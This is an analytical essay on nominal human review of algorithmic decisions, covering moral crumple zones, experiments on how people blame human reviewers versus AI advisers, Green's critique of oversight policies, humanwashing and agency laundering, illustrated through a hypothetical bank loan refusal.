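When a reviewed decision is wrong, the person who signed it is easy to blame because the signature ties a named individual to the outcome. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, argues that people may blame the human closest to an automated system's failure even when others had at least as much control over it.

### The moral crumple zone

A car's crumple zone collapses in a collision to absorb the force and protect the people inside. Elish, an anthropologist, calls a person a moral crumple zone if they absorb the blame when an automated system they had limited control over fails. This protects the technology's reputation for working properly, while the nearest human operator looks like the faulty part. An organization may put someone in this position on purpose or by accident.

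The process begins when engineers automate most of a task and keep a person to supervise the machine or take over in an emergency. That person now does less, sees only what the display shows and loses skill from lack of practice, but keeps the same formal responsibility. US aviation rules, for example, still make the pilot in command directly responsible for operating the aircraft, although software controls most of the flight. After an accident, reporters and investigators can easily point to what the operator did in the last few minutes. The decisions of designers, managers and regulators are harder to trace because they may have been made years earlier and involved many people.

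Elish's first case is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. A relief valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. A valve that a maintenance worker had left closed two days earlier blocked the replacement supply, and nothing in the control room showed that it was closed. The operators had to infer the water level from an auxiliary tank, wrongly concluded that there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. Over a third of the core melted. Less than two weeks later, the Los Angeles Times ran a front-page headline blaming the accident primarily on human error. Elish accepts that the operators made the accident worse, but adds that managers had ignored weeks of trouble with the clogged pipe that started it and that the control room's design gave the operators misleading information.

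Her second case is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 and killed 228 people. Ice blocked the sensors that measure airspeed, the autopilot disconnected, and a pilot pulled the nose up when he needed to lower it. The stall warning then became misleading, because it went silent when the nose was so high that the computer rejected the readings, and sounded again whenever a pilot began to lower it. American news reports focused on the pilots' confusion. One mentioned only in its second half that Airbus knew about the icing problem and had begun to replace the sensors.

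In 2018, a self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian in Arizona with a safety driver at the wheel. The software had misclassified the pedestrian, and Uber's system had disabled the car's built-in automatic braking. Within days, the local police chief suggested that Uber was probably not at fault and that the driver might face charges. Police said the driver had been streaming a television show, so she may have deserved part of the blame. Elish questions the safety driver's role, because research has long shown that people who monitor a mostly reliable machine are bad at taking over suddenly.

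Elish also describes a failure for which the operators escaped blame. In the 1980s, the Therac-25, a computerized radiation therapy machine, gave patients massive overdoses in six known accidents. Its screen indicated that it had not delivered a dose, so technicians gave another. By the time the press reported the accidents, months of inquiries had already traced the fault to the manufacturer. Elish infers that moral crumple zones are most likely to form right after a widely publicized accident. The operators' position also matters. The Therac-25 technicians had no way of knowing that anything was wrong, whereas the operators at Three Mile Island knew but lacked the information or authority to fix it.

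A few famous accidents can show that blame sometimes falls on an operator in this way, but not how often it does. Headlines also reflect reporters' judgment, which may differ from the public's or a jury's.

### Signing 400 files a day

Suppose the officer at Maya's bank must clear 400 recommendations in an eight-hour day, or one every 72 seconds. If 3% of the recommendations are wrong and the officer catches two of the day's 12 errors, the officer signs ten wrong decisions a day, or 2,200 in a working year of 220 days. The officer's name is on all of them, although the officer chose neither the software nor the workload. A manager who cut the daily quota, or an engineer who fixed a common input error, might prevent far more wrong decisions than the officer could by trying harder.

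The bank's rules could even make the officer responsible for every error by definition. Elish describes such a rule in aviation, where an autopilot counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over. If the crew then fails to cope, the failure counts as the pilot's. A bank that approves software on the condition that an officer checks its output could similarly treat each wrong decision as the officer's failure to check.

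The comparison with accidents is limited because wrong loan refusals, unlike a plane crash, harm people one at a time and seldom reach the news. Critics of Cigna and the Home Office also focused on the institutions, whose many reviewers were mostly unknown to the public. A judge or caseworker named on one notorious decision is in a position more like the pilot's. Reviewers may also face blame within their organization that outsiders never hear about, as Polish counselors feared.

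### A judge who almost always follows the software

In *Fumble! Anti-Human Bias in the Wake of Socio-Technical System Failures*, Avery (2022) tested how people blame a reviewer who rarely disagrees. The 130 participants, all US residents eligible for jury service, read about a court where the judge must review every bail recommendation but departs from only a few a year, if any. In the case they judged, police arrest a 26-year-old Black man for assault and battery. The judge follows a recommendation to set bail at $40,000, although $5,000 would arguably be more standard. The man cannot pay and spends significant time in jail before the charges are dismissed. Researchers auditing the court later conclude that the decision was possibly the result of racial bias.

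Half of the participants read that the recommendation came from an AI system, and half read that it came from a trained human expert. They divided the fault on a scale from 0 ("definitely the judge") to 100 (definitely the adviser), with 50 for equal fault. Participants put more of the fault on the judge when the judge had followed an AI system (an average of 37.6) than when the judge had followed a human (46.8; p = .02). The reported standard errors imply that the true difference could be from about 1 to 17 points.

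Avery suggests that people look for someone capable of moral judgment to blame. Participants rated the judge's moral capacity for the task at 63 out of 100, the human expert's at 50 and the AI system's at 18, and they tended to assign more fault to those they rated higher. When one of two contributors seems incapable of wrongdoing, the other gets a larger share of the blame. But a single scale with the judge at one end and the adviser at the other cannot show whether people blamed the judge more severely. The judge's share would also rise if participants thought equally badly of the judge in both versions and only blamed the AI system less than the human expert.

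In a follow-up, 80 people read the AI version, and half of them also learned that people are very poor at catching an automated system's failures and that this judge had no way to tell whether the AI was right. Their average was 49.4, compared with 38.3 for the others (p = .04). People evidently take a reviewer's lack of control into account when someone explains it to them, but the informed group still gave the judge about half of the blame.

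Avery's experiments on cars had similar results, but they are weaker evidence because each had only about 30 participants. In every accident, the AI had already told the human to take over, so the human was driving. Participants put most of the fault on the driver, whether the alternative was the AI, its developers or the company that made it. They put less on drivers who had only just taken over. When the AI handed over in a heavy rainstorm after hours of driving and the crash came moments later, the average rating was 36 on a scale from 0 for the driver to 100 for the developers. When the driver had been in control for an hour, it was 3.

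### When a human monitor fails to step in

A reviewer who signs a wrong recommendation resembles a driver who fails to correct a self-driving car. Awad, Levine and colleagues studied that situation in *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes*. They described cars with two drivers, one who steers and one who monitors and intervenes if necessary. Either could be a human or a machine. In the central cases, the first driver stays on course toward a pedestrian, the second fails to swerve, and the pedestrian dies. Participants rated each driver's blame separately from 0 to 100, so blaming one more did not force them to blame the other less.

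The table shows how much more blame participants placed on the human when both drivers made a mistake. In the first three studies, the rating combines blame with causal responsibility.

| Study | Participants | How the case was presented | Additional blame on the human |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 786 | Short description | 16.9 points |
| 2 | 382 | Short description | 17.5 points |
| 3 | 389 | Dilemma between killing one pedestrian and killing five | 3.6 points |
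| 4 | 375 | Realistic newspaper article | 10.7 points |
| 5 | 2,000, nationally representative of the US | Realistic newspaper article | 2.6 points |

The effect runs in the same direction in every study but is smallest in the sample that best represents the public. Studies 4 and 5 used the same kind of article, so the different sample probably accounts for much of the drop from 10.7 to 2.6 points. A penalty of 2.6 points out of 100 is statistically significant (p = .003) but too small to explain on its own why a safety driver or a judge would take most of the blame for a failure.

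The effect on blame for the machine was larger. In the second study, participants gave a fully automated car or its manufacturer an average of 75.6 points of blame for killing the pedestrian. When a human monitor also failed to act, the average fell to 59.5, although the car had made the same mistake. This is close to what Elish describes, because adding a fallible human made the technology look less culpable.

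Awad and colleagues also tested cases in which the first driver is right and the second wrongly takes over, as when a reviewer overrides a correct recommendation. Participants blamed whichever driver had intervened, human or machine. The regression for their first study implies a blame rating of about 85 for a human monitor who wrongly intervenes and about 76 for one who wrongly does nothing. The machine that drives first is rated about 19 in the first case but about 61 in the second. If people judge loan officers the same way, an officer who is unsure about a file has a reason to sign, because a wrong signature brings slightly less blame than a wrong override and the software shares that blame.

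### Evidence that people do not single out humans

People might blame a monitor, whether human or machine, because it has a duty to catch mistakes. *Who's to Blame?* (Meier, Wylie and Laham, 2025) reports three experiments with 628 people on harm involving a human and a machine, each acting on its own, in driving, medicine and military operations. Participants blamed whichever agent had violated a norm, and this effect was no stronger for humans than for machines. In the third experiment, the more they blamed one agent, the less they blamed the other, regardless of which was human.

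Neither agent in these experiments was reviewing the other, so the results do not contradict the findings about monitors and judges. They suggest that being human is not enough to attract extra blame when the machine seems to act independently. A reviewer, however, has a duty to check, and violates a norm by signing without checking, even if the recommendation came from elsewhere. This puts the officer with 72 seconds per file in an awkward position, because the bank requires a check but does not allow enough time for it. Whether people blame the officer or the bank may depend on whether they know about the time limit.

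*The Algorithm Let Them Do It; The Algorithm Helped Them Do It?* (2022) tested decisions in courts, hiring, admissions and healthcare whose results suggested racial bias. Participants held the human decision-maker less responsible when an AI system had contributed to the decision. A human adviser's contribution had about the same effect. These findings come from a brief summary that gives no sample or effect sizes, so they deserve less weight than the others.

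It can still be reconciled with Avery's result, which compares two kinds of adviser and includes no judge who decides alone. As an invented example, suppose people assign 80 points of responsibility to a judge who decides alone and 60 to one who follows advice from any source. If they also assign 60 points to a human adviser but only 35 to an AI system, the judge's share of the total is 50% with the human and 63% with the AI system. Following the AI system's advice would then reduce the judge's responsibility, but the system would bear less responsibility than a human adviser would.

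If a bank has its officers sign off on an algorithm's scores instead of deciding alone, they could be blamed less for each wrong decision. But each officer would also sign many more decisions, and so probably many more wrong ones.

### Blame higher up the organization

Elish is mainly concerned that designers and managers escape blame. Experiments that compare a human only with a machine cannot test this. *In the loop, out of sync* (2026), a conference abstract anonymized for review, describes two experiments that come closer to doing so. Their 780 participants read about a hospital where an AI system wrongly gave a patient low priority and the patient died. They then rated the responsibility of the AI system, the nurse who operated it, the IT staff who designed it and the hospital board that commissioned it.

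In the first experiment, the nurse either had to authorize each decision (a "gate" in Baum and Laux's terms), could intervene when necessary (a "switch") or had no control once the hospital had deployed the system. Participants held the nurse about equally responsible in the first two versions and much less responsible in the third, by at least 1.39 standard deviations. An organization that moves its staff from approving every decision to vetoing a few should therefore not expect people to hold the staff less responsible.

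The second experiment also varied whether the system met two conditions that philosophers have proposed for meaningful human control. The system must respond to the reasons that the people involved would consider decisive, and at least one person must understand its capabilities and limits. Meeting these conditions changed ratings of the IT staff by about 0.3 standard deviations and ratings of the board by about 0.4. It had no detectable effect on ratings of the nurse, although the experiment, with 520 people, had about an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.25 standard deviations.

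People therefore do blame those higher up for a badly designed system, contrary to the strongest reading of the crumple-zone argument. But they don't blame the nurse any less as a result. This differs from the trade-off that Meier and colleagues found, perhaps because people can hold several members of an organization responsible for different failures. Neither condition concerned the nurse's time or authority, so describing a nurse with 72 seconds per patient might still have changed the ratings.

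### How responsible overseers feel

Reviewers also judge themselves. In *Don't blame me*, Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026) had 274 people oversee a simulated delivery drone through ten emergencies. Each time, participants saw six possible actions and had up to seven seconds to choose one or reject them all. Depending on the group, an AI system left all six actions available or blocked two, four or five of them as unsafe. In the last round, the drone crashed regardless of what the participant chose. Participants then rated statements such as "I was responsible for the crash of the drone" from 1 to 7.

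Participants with only one available action felt less responsible than those with two, four or six, and the other three groups did not differ significantly. Participants with one action also saw themselves as less of a cause of the crash, but they did not hold the developer more responsible than the other groups did. According to the abstract, they did not hold the AI system more responsible either, but the results section reports a significant difference on this measure between the groups with one and six actions, so it is unclear whether participants shifted any responsibility to the machine.

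Every available action in the last round led to a crash, so having more options did not help participants prevent it. Those with at least two options still felt more responsible, so their sense of responsibility followed the appearance of choice more closely than their actual control. An officer who can click "approve" or "reject" may also feel responsible for errors that no one could catch in 72 seconds. But the participants were inexperienced and nothing real was at stake. Someone who signs hundreds of files a day might come to feel much less responsible for each.

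Faas and colleagues warn that designers might exploit this by offering overseers pseudo-choices. Their own task included one. Participants could always reject every action but rarely did, presumably because doing nothing would not resolve the emergency. A reviewer who can reject a recommendation but has no other way to clear the case faces a similar choice.

### Answerable to whom, and for what

Some people want a reviewer so that someone will answer for the decision, either by explaining it and putting it right or by taking the blame. Maya mostly needs the first. An officer who studied her file can tell her why the bank refused the loan and may be able to reopen the case. An officer who only signed can tell her little beyond the score, but the bank can still discipline that officer if the refusal causes a scandal. If the bank then keeps the same software and workload, the next officer will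 sign the same errors. The crumple-zone critique is an objection to holding people answerable for decisions they don't control.

Believing that a person really made a decision could make people both more accepting of it and more inclined to blame the person who signed it. If Maya believes this of the officer, she may see the refusal as more legitimate when the letter arrives, and be angrier with the officer when she learns that the software misread her income. Experiments on legitimacy mostly measure the first reaction, because participants rate a procedure without learning of any error. Experiments on blame begin with a death, a crash or an unjust detention, so they measure the second.

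None of the studies discussed here measured blame and perceived legitimacy together, so the closest evidence comes from comparing two of them. Fine, Berthelot and Marsh found that judges who relied fully on an AI tool seemed less legitimate, and Avery found that people put more than half of the fault on a judge who almost always followed one. Both results fit the view that people expect a judge to exercise judgment, but the studies used different participants and different cases.

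The experiment suggested earlier for Maya's bank, in which participants give a second rating after learning how the officers work, could be extended to measure both. Some participants would see a refusal letter signed by an officer, others would see an unsigned one, and all would learn that the software had misread Maya's income. They would then rate separately how much they blame the officer, the manager, the bank and the software company. Comparing the two groups would show whether a signature only adds blame for the officer or also reduces blame for the bank.

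## The argument that nominal review legitimizes without protecting

Critics of human review worry that the signature on Maya's letter does more for the bank than for Maya. Their argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Adding a human reviewer to an automated procedure raises its perceived legitimacy.
2. The increase depends little on what the reviewer does.
3. Reviewers often cannot or do not correct the algorithm's errors.
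4. Therefore, requiring human review can win acceptance for a faulty system without protecting the people it affects.

The conclusion is only that nominal review can legitimize decisions without protecting people, so the premises need to be true together in some real settings, but not in all. The argument would prove little if reviewers reassured people only in courts and failed to correct errors only in banks.

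### How far the premises hold

Adding a human reviewer raised ratings in the German survey and in the court experiments of Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues, but made no detectable difference in the experiments on Kim's loan and the Mechanical Turk qualification. The premise that review legitimizes decisions holds best for those that seem to call for individual judgment. Even then, higher ratings may not mean that people would more readily accept a real refusal.

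A reviewer's work affects perceived legitimacy only if people know about it. Ratings were lower when participants read that an official usually follows the algorithm or that a judge relies fully on an AI tool, but real organizations seldom disclose such things. In the German experiment with refusal letters, signed letters scored higher than automated ones, although participants read nothing about how the official had worked. The argument therefore holds even if people care about rubber-stamping, as long as they can't see it.

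The evidence that reviewers often fail to correct errors is strong, but some succeed, as in the default-judgment experiment and in Allegheny County. *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) describes a case in which reviewers may have helped a great deal, yet the system remained very faulty. Michigan's unemployment agency used a program called MIDAS to find benefit fraud. The program flagged people, sent questionnaires to mailboxes that many of them did not monitor, charged those who failed to reply and began to take their wages and tax refunds, all without human involvement. An audit later found that 93% of its accusations were wrong, compared with 44% where a person had reviewed the case.

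Review cut the error rate by slightly more than half if the two groups of cases were otherwise alike, but staff may have received easier cases. After a class-action lawsuit, the state promised to involve a person in every finding of fraud. That promise might reassure claimants even though nearly half of the accusations that people had reviewed were false. Review can therefore protect some people and still lead the public to accept the system more than it should.

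None of the studies discussed here measured both perceived legitimacy and errors in the same system, so the argument depends on combining evidence from similar settings. The settings match most closely for bail. Brief review satisfied participants in the court experiments, and Green and Chen's laboratory participants were poor at judging when to depart from a bail algorithm. However, the laboratory participants would have done better by copying the algorithm every time. Where that is true, a judge who approves every recommendation does not make predictions less accurate, so critics need some objection to nominal review besides the errors it leaves uncorrected.

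### Green's survey of oversight policies

Green (2022) gives the most detailed version of the argument in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*. He collected 41 documents that require or recommend human oversight of public-sector algorithms and sorted them by the kind of oversight they call for.

| What the documents call for | Documents | Green's objection |
|---|---|---|
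| Limits on decisions made "solely" by automated means | 20 | An agency can avoid the limits by adding a nominal reviewer |
| Human discretion over the decision | 14 | People tend to override algorithms in harmful ways |
| "Meaningful" human involvement | 7 | No document defines it precisely, and its usual ingredients seldom improve decisions |

These numbers don't show how common each approach is worldwide. Ten of the 41 documents concern risk assessments in US criminal justice and child welfare, which Green sought out because they were controversial. All ten emphasize discretion.

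Human involvement is usually considered meaningful if reviewers have the authority to disagree, understand the algorithm and consider all the relevant information. Green argues that judges already have this authority and often use it to detain people whom the software would release. Explanations can increase people's trust in wrong recommendations, and people still defer too much after training and explicit instructions to check. He also cites a study in which London police using live facial recognition judged its matches to be correct three times as often as they actually were.

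Green concludes that people cannot reliably oversee algorithms. He acknowledges the exception in Allegheny County, and the default-judgment experiment has since provided another. The evidence supports a narrower claim, that nobody should assume a reviewer will catch errors without testing whether they do. That claim is enough to support his proposal for reform.

His second charge is that oversight policies legitimize faulty algorithms. He means mainly that they reassure legislators, courts and the public about adopting a system, which is different from persuading Maya to accept a refusal. His main example is *State v. Loomis*, a 2016 case in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed sentencing judges to consult COMPAS, a program that estimates the risk of rearrest. The court was worried about errors and bias, so it required a list of concerns to accompany the score and relied on judges' discretion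 to deal with them. It also upheld Loomis's sentence, reasoning that the trial court would have imposed the same one without the score.

Green finds this circular. If a score isn't allowed to change any sentence, there is no reason to use it, but it can't improve sentencing without changing some. The court's finding about Loomis is less contradictory than this suggests, because a score could change other people's sentences without changing his. But those people would then depend on their judges' ability to tell good scores from bad ones. The case is good evidence that human discretion can make a tool acceptable to a court, but it doesn't show how defendants regard the tool. Nor do the public's fairness ratings show what persuades courts.

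Green argues that if a system needs many overrides, the agency should improve it or stop using it. A simple calculation supports this argument for very poor systems. He reports that Detroit's police chief admitted the department's facial recognition was wrong 96% of the time. Suppose it produces 100 matches, four of them right, and a careful detective keeps those four and rejects nine in ten of the wrong ones. About 14 matches remain, and about ten of them point to the wrong person.

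He adds that even perfect reviewers would legitimize systems that are unjust for reasons other than error, such as tools that expand surveillance. Better oversight would then make matters worse, because critics would find it harder to argue against using the tool at all. This is a separate argument that requires first showing the system is unjust. Someone who objects to credit scoring itself might apply it to Maya's bank, but anyone who objects only to mistaken refusals should welcome an officer who catches them.

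### Making agencies justify the algorithm first

Green proposes a process he calls institutional oversight to replace the assumption that oversight works. Before using an algorithm in a high-stakes decision, a public agency would have to explain in writing why doing so is appropriate. The agency would first ask whether the use crosses a "red line", such as a violation of fundamental rights that greater accuracy could not fix.

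It would then consider how much discretion the decision needs and how trustworthy the algorithm is. When a decision needs a lot of discretion and the algorithm is untrustworthy, people should decide alone. When a decision needs little discretion and the algorithm has passed rigorous tests, the algorithm can do most or all of the work, and too much human involvement might make decisions worse. In the remaining cases, people should decide by default, using the algorithm only where research shows that it improves their decisions.

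An agency that wants to combine the two would also have to show that the combination works. Green suggests testing the system first on laypeople, which is quick and cheap, and then on practitioners in a laboratory. After launch, the agency would keep monitoring how staff use the system, for instance by checking overrides for racial disparities. Under this rule, Poland's labor ministry would have had to show in advance that counselors with a few minutes per interview could recognize a wrong profile.

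The public, or a body accountable to it, would then have to approve the plan. One of Green's models is a 2018 ordinance in Cambridge, Massachusetts, that requires city departments to get the council's approval before they use surveillance technology. For state and federal agencies, he suggests the existing procedure of publishing a proposed rule, inviting comments and responding to them.

This proposal addresses unearned acceptance because a reviewer would count as a safeguard only after tests had shown that reviewers help. However, a long approval process could delay an algorithm that reduces mistakes. If staff make 150 mistakes in 1,000 decisions when working alone and would make 100 with the algorithm, every 1,000 decisions made during the delay include 50 avoidable mistakes. Laboratory results may also not hold in an office with a backlog, which is why the later monitoring matters. And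 nominal review might reassure council members as easily as anyone else, so public approval would add protection only if the council looked at the test results and not just at the promise that a person will make the final decision.

### Apparent and actual involvement

Brennan-Marquez, Levy and Susser (2019), in *Strange Loops*, had earlier separated two questions that people tend to confuse: whether a person is involved in a decision, and whether a person appears to be. The answers can combine in four ways. They count a person as involved only if that person has meaningful influence over particular cases.

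| | A person influences the case | No person influences the case |
|---|---|---|
| **A person appears to be involved** | Manifest humanity: a doctor makes a diagnosis with the help of a scan | Skeuomorphic humanity: a clerk announces a result that the clerk has no power to change |
| **No person appears to be involved** | Faux automation: workers transcribe receipts that customers think an app has read | Full automation: a lottery |

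A skeuomorph is a design feature that once had a function and survives as ornament, like the shutter sound of a phone camera. Brennan-Marquez and colleagues apply the idea to people. Their example is a clerk at a motor vehicle office who refuses to register a car because the driver's insurance card is digital rather than paper. The driver sees a person and expects that a good argument might help, but the clerk has no authority to make an exception.

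They identify two harms. The driver wastes effort on someone who can't help, and may not look for a person who can. The public, meanwhile, can't properly debate whether a computer should make these decisions if it believes that people still make them. This second harm can occur even if every decision is right. A town's residents might accept software that registers cars but object to software that removes children from their parents, and they can't express either view if they think people are making both decisions.

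Maya's signing officer doesn't fit neatly into the table. If the bank forbids the officer to depart from the score, the officer is clearly ornamental, but one who may depart from it and never opens a file has authority without influence. Brennan-Marquez and colleagues acknowledge that their yes-or-no questions are a simplification, and that people may know a human is present but misunderstand the human's role. This is probably the usual form of nominal review. Maya knows that an officer signed her refusal but is wrong about what signing involved.

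They think a human-seeming machine can be acceptable if its benefits outweigh the drawbacks of deception. A care robot, for example, might comfort a patient partly because it feels human, and a familiar appearance can help people get used to new technology.

### The language of loops

In *Humanwashing*, Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) make a similar charge against the phrase "human in the loop". They model their title on greenwashing, in which companies exaggerate how environmentally friendly they are. Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues used "humanwashing" for nominal involvement itself, whereas Wilson and colleagues are concerned with descriptions of a process that lead readers to assume the person makes it safe.

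They trace the phrase to control engineering, where a sensor sends information to a controller, the controller instructs a motor, and the sensor registers the effect. An engineer can watch this loop and step in. A loan decision has no comparable loop, since Maya's data go in, a refusal comes out, and nothing returns to the start. In everyday speech, keeping someone "in the loop" only means keeping them informed. The phrase can therefore suggest that the officer has an engineer's control over a machine when the officer merely receives its output. Some systems learn from people's feedback in a loop, but Wilson and colleagues point out that such feedback is a way to train a system, not to oversee its decisions.

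They recommend asking what effect the person has on decisions and what evidence there is for it. If no effect is evident, they regard the phrase as probable humanwashing. This is a good question to ask a bank, but a lack of evidence is a weak basis for the accusation. The software may be so accurate that the officer rarely has anything to correct, or the bank may never have measured the officer's effect. The paper is an argument about language and includes no count of how often companies use the phrase misleadingly.

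Wilson and colleagues also cite Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues' review of more than 100 studies, in which combinations of people and AI did worse on average than the better of the two alone. The losses occurred in decision tasks and where the AI outperformed people. Wilson and colleagues infer that better models may lead to poorer outcomes, which doesn't follow. Suppose an AI system is right 80% of the time alone and a person using it is right 78% of the time, while a better system is right 95% of the time and a person using it 90%. The loss from adding the person grows from two percentage points to five, but the person's error rate falls from 22% to 10%.

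### Shedding responsibility

A reviewer can also shield the organization that chose the system from criticism. Green observes that agencies and vendors can promote an algorithm as better than human judgment and, when someone criticizes it, reply that a human makes the decision. Austria's public employment service has praised its algorithm for job seekers as objective and precise. When the public raised concerns, it called the same algorithm a "second opinion" that staff must review.

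In *Agency Laundering and Information Technologies* (2019), the philosophers Rubel, Castro and Pham call this wrong "agency laundering". An organization launders its agency when it has a technology or process act for it and lets this obscure its own moral responsibility, so that others don't demand an account of bad results. A bank that told Maya, "We chose this software, we set the officers' workload, and we answer for both," would have delegated the decision about her openly, which is not laundering. With a nominal reviewer, the bank can deflect responsibility to the software when Maya complains to an officer, and to the officer when a journalist asks about the software.

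Something similar happened in Detroit after police arrested a Black man because of a false facial recognition match. According to Green, all three companies behind the system blamed the people who had used it. The police chief blamed "sloppy" investigative work, said facial recognition had not failed, and noted that the detective and a commanding officer had faced discipline. Green agrees that the investigation was poor, but objects that the chief and the vendors had deployed a tool with known weaknesses in recognizing Black faces in the US city with the largest share of Black residents.

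Shifting blame in this way can also keep a faulty system in use. Crootof and colleagues describe the 2017 collision of the destroyer USS John McCain, which killed ten sailors. Crew members had transferred steering control between stations without realizing it. The Navy charged the captain with homicide. It then committed almost half a billion dollars to installing a modified version of the same navigation system on its destroyers, though it later decided to replace the touchscreen controls.

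These cases show that organizations try to pass on responsibility, but they don't show that the public accepts it. In the hospital experiment on responsibility, participants judged the board and the IT staff partly by how well the system met conditions for human control. If people do the same outside experiments, a nominal reviewer hides less of the organization's responsibility than the organization hopes. The moral crumple zone and agency laundering are also separate problems, because an officer can take unfair blame even if the bank accepts its full share, and a bank can escape scrutiny without anyone blaming the officer.

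### Nine roles for a reviewer

Many defenders of human review value it for reasons other than catching errors. Crootof and colleagues list nine roles that policymakers might want a person in the loop to play, some admirable and some not. They complain that policymakers rarely say which role they intend, so it is impossible to tell whether the person is succeeding. If Maya's officer signs without reading her file, few of these roles are of much value to her.

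| Role | What the person is there to do | If the officer does not read the file |
|---|---|---|
| Corrective | Fix errors, adapt the result to the case, counteract bias | Lost |
| Resilience | Take over or stop the system when it fails | Remains for breakdowns that are obvious without the file |
| Justificatory | Give reasons for the decision | The officer can only pass on the software's reasons or invent some |
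| Dignitary | Protect the dignity of the person affected | Disputed |
| Accountability | Bear liability or censure | Remains on paper |
| Stand-in | Prove that something was done, or represent human values | Remains as proof of a signature |
| Friction | Slow the process down | Remains, slightly |
| Warm body | Keep a human job | Remains |
| Interface | Connect the system with its users | Remains |

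Besides spotting wrong figures, a human reviewer can correct for assumptions that don't fit a particular case. Crootof and colleagues give the example of software that calculates the risk of a treatment on the assumption that the patient can have a blood transfusion. This is reasonable for most people but wrong for a Jehovah's Witness who refuses transfusions on religious grounds. A doctor who knows the patient can adjust the estimate, but only if the review involves more than signing it.

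The roles that survive mostly benefit someone other than Maya. A warm-body rule helps the officer keep a job, and a signature helps the bank show that it followed a procedure. Of these roles, the interface role probably helps her most, because an officer on the phone can tell her how to appeal. The bank could provide that help without having the officer sign anything.

The justificatory role is harder to judge. Crootof and colleagues argue that reasons help make a decision legitimate because they let people decide whether to live with it or contest it. But they concede that a person could make a decision look more legitimate without giving accurate reasons. If an officer who hasn't read the file tells Maya that her income was too low, the explanation is useful only if the software's decision was actually based on that. An automated letter could have given the same reason, and in the German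 letter experiment such reasons raised ratings more than a signature did.

### Dignity and trading places

The dignitary defence starts from the idea that a person is treated as an object when a computer decides something important about her. The legal scholar Lee Bygrave, whom Crootof and colleagues quote, worries about people's "data shadows" replacing the people themselves. In a strong version of the defence, involving a human is respectful in itself. In a weaker version, it is respectful because of what the human does, such as taking account of unusual circumstances or letting the person contest the decision. But another legal scholar, Tal Zarsky, has called the view that automated decisions are inherently degrading "neo-Luddite".

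The weaker version fails if the officer doesn't read the file, because the officer then does none of those things. The strong version also has trouble. An officer who sees only the score is looking at Maya's data shadow, which is what Bygrave objected to, and looking at the same number a second time doesn't seem to treat her as a person.

Human contact may still have value, however, if receiving bad news from a person is different from being judged by one. Brennan-Marquez and colleagues discuss an American family who were upset in 2019 when a hospital doctor appeared by video on a robot's screen to tell a patient that he was dying. The family objected to the way the news arrived, even though a person delivered it. An officer who telephones Maya, breaks the news kindly and stays on the line may give her something of value. That is a reason to call her, but the officer can do so while saying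 openly that the software decided.

Another defence is that there is value in being judged by someone who could be in the same position. Brennan-Marquez and colleagues cite an article on "role-reversible judgment" by Brennan-Marquez and Stephen Henderson, which argues that equality requires decision-makers and the people they judge to be able, in principle, to trade places, and that this matters whatever the outcome. A juror may one day be a defendant and a loan officer may one day need a loan, but software will never be in either position. An essay in Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship, similarly argues that courts and agencies owe people a hearing before someone who can feel what a prison term or the loss of benefits would mean.

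This defence can justify human judgment even when software is more accurate, so evidence that reviewers make mistakes doesn't refute it. But it doesn't justify an officer signing files unread, because that officer hasn't learned enough about Maya to imagine being in her place. The Jotwell essay invokes a principle from the US Supreme Court case *Morgan v. United States*, that "the one who hears must be the one who decides", and objects to people merely gathering data for machines with more authority. If Maya explains her operation to an officer and the software then settles the matter, the bank has separated the hearing from the decision. The principle comes from public administration, though, and a private lender arguably owes its customers less.

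### A power that officers rarely use

A defender could also argue that the power to override helps prevent faults even if officers seldom use it, because a bank that knows its officers might discover faults has a reason to prevent them. This resembles the resilience role, in which the person matters only in the rare cases when something goes badly wrong.

The argument works for an officer who opens a few files at random. Suppose the software handles 400 applications a day and misreads the income on 20 of them. If the officer opens each file with a probability of 5%, the chance of opening at least one of the 20 is

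1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%

After five days, with 100 misread applications, the chance that the officer has checked at least one of them is over 99%. If the officer recognizes the fault and the bank fixes it, checking one file in 20 protects every later applicant from that fault. It does little for applicants already refused, because 19 out of 20 of their files go unreviewed unless the bank reopens them.

An officer who never opens a file cannot find the fault. The power might still deter careless developers who don't know that nobody looks, much as an empty speed camera slows drivers. But the bank's managers, who have the most control over the software, can see how long officers spend on each file, so they are the least likely to believe the threat. The defence therefore supports properly reviewing a small share of files and repairing the faults found, but it gives no reason to value a signature on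 every file.

### Whether nominal review deceives people

Deceiving someone means deliberately giving her a false belief or keeping her in one, and it doesn't require a false statement. A refusal letter signed by an officer may contain nothing untrue, but Maya will probably infer that the officer considered her application. If the bank knows that the officer didn't, and uses the signature because it makes customers less likely to complain, it deceives her.

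The bank's managers may sincerely believe that their officers read the files, and legislators who require human review may sincerely believe that it works. Green calls this a "false sense of security". People who have it may be negligent, but they are not deceiving anyone. A manager who has seen a report that officers spend five seconds on each file can no longer claim to be mistaken.

Telling people how little an official does can show how much their acceptance depends on deception. Hermstrüwer and Langenbach's participants knew that the low-involvement official usually relied on the computer, but they still rated the procedure as fairer than a decision by the computer alone. An agency that disclosed the same fact could gain that extra approval without deceiving anyone. The approval might still be based on a mistake, because people who know that an official checks some cases may overestimate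 how many errors the checks catch.

Nominal review would still be deceptive if the software were accurate, because Maya would still falsely believe that a person had considered her case. Accuracy does reduce the harm. If 10% of 400 refusals are wrong, 40 wrongly refused people may decide not to appeal because they think an officer has already checked their cases. If 1% are wrong, only four people are in that position. Correctly refused applicants who care only about getting the right answer lose almost nothing, but those who wanted a person to consider their case have not received that.

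Appearances sometimes deserve protection in their own right. Brennan-Marquez and colleagues point out that American judges must withdraw from a case if they merely seem partial, because public confidence in courts matters. That rule doesn't justify the bank's nominal review. When a judge withdraws, another judge still hears the parties, but nominal review makes it look as if a person has judged the case when no one has.

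An accurate system also gives the bank less reason to hide how it decides. A bank that trusts its software could write to Maya, "Our software made this decision. An officer will read your file if you ask." This letter might get a lower fairness rating than a signed one, and the bank would have to pay officers to read the files of those who asked.

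## Legal tests for real human involvement

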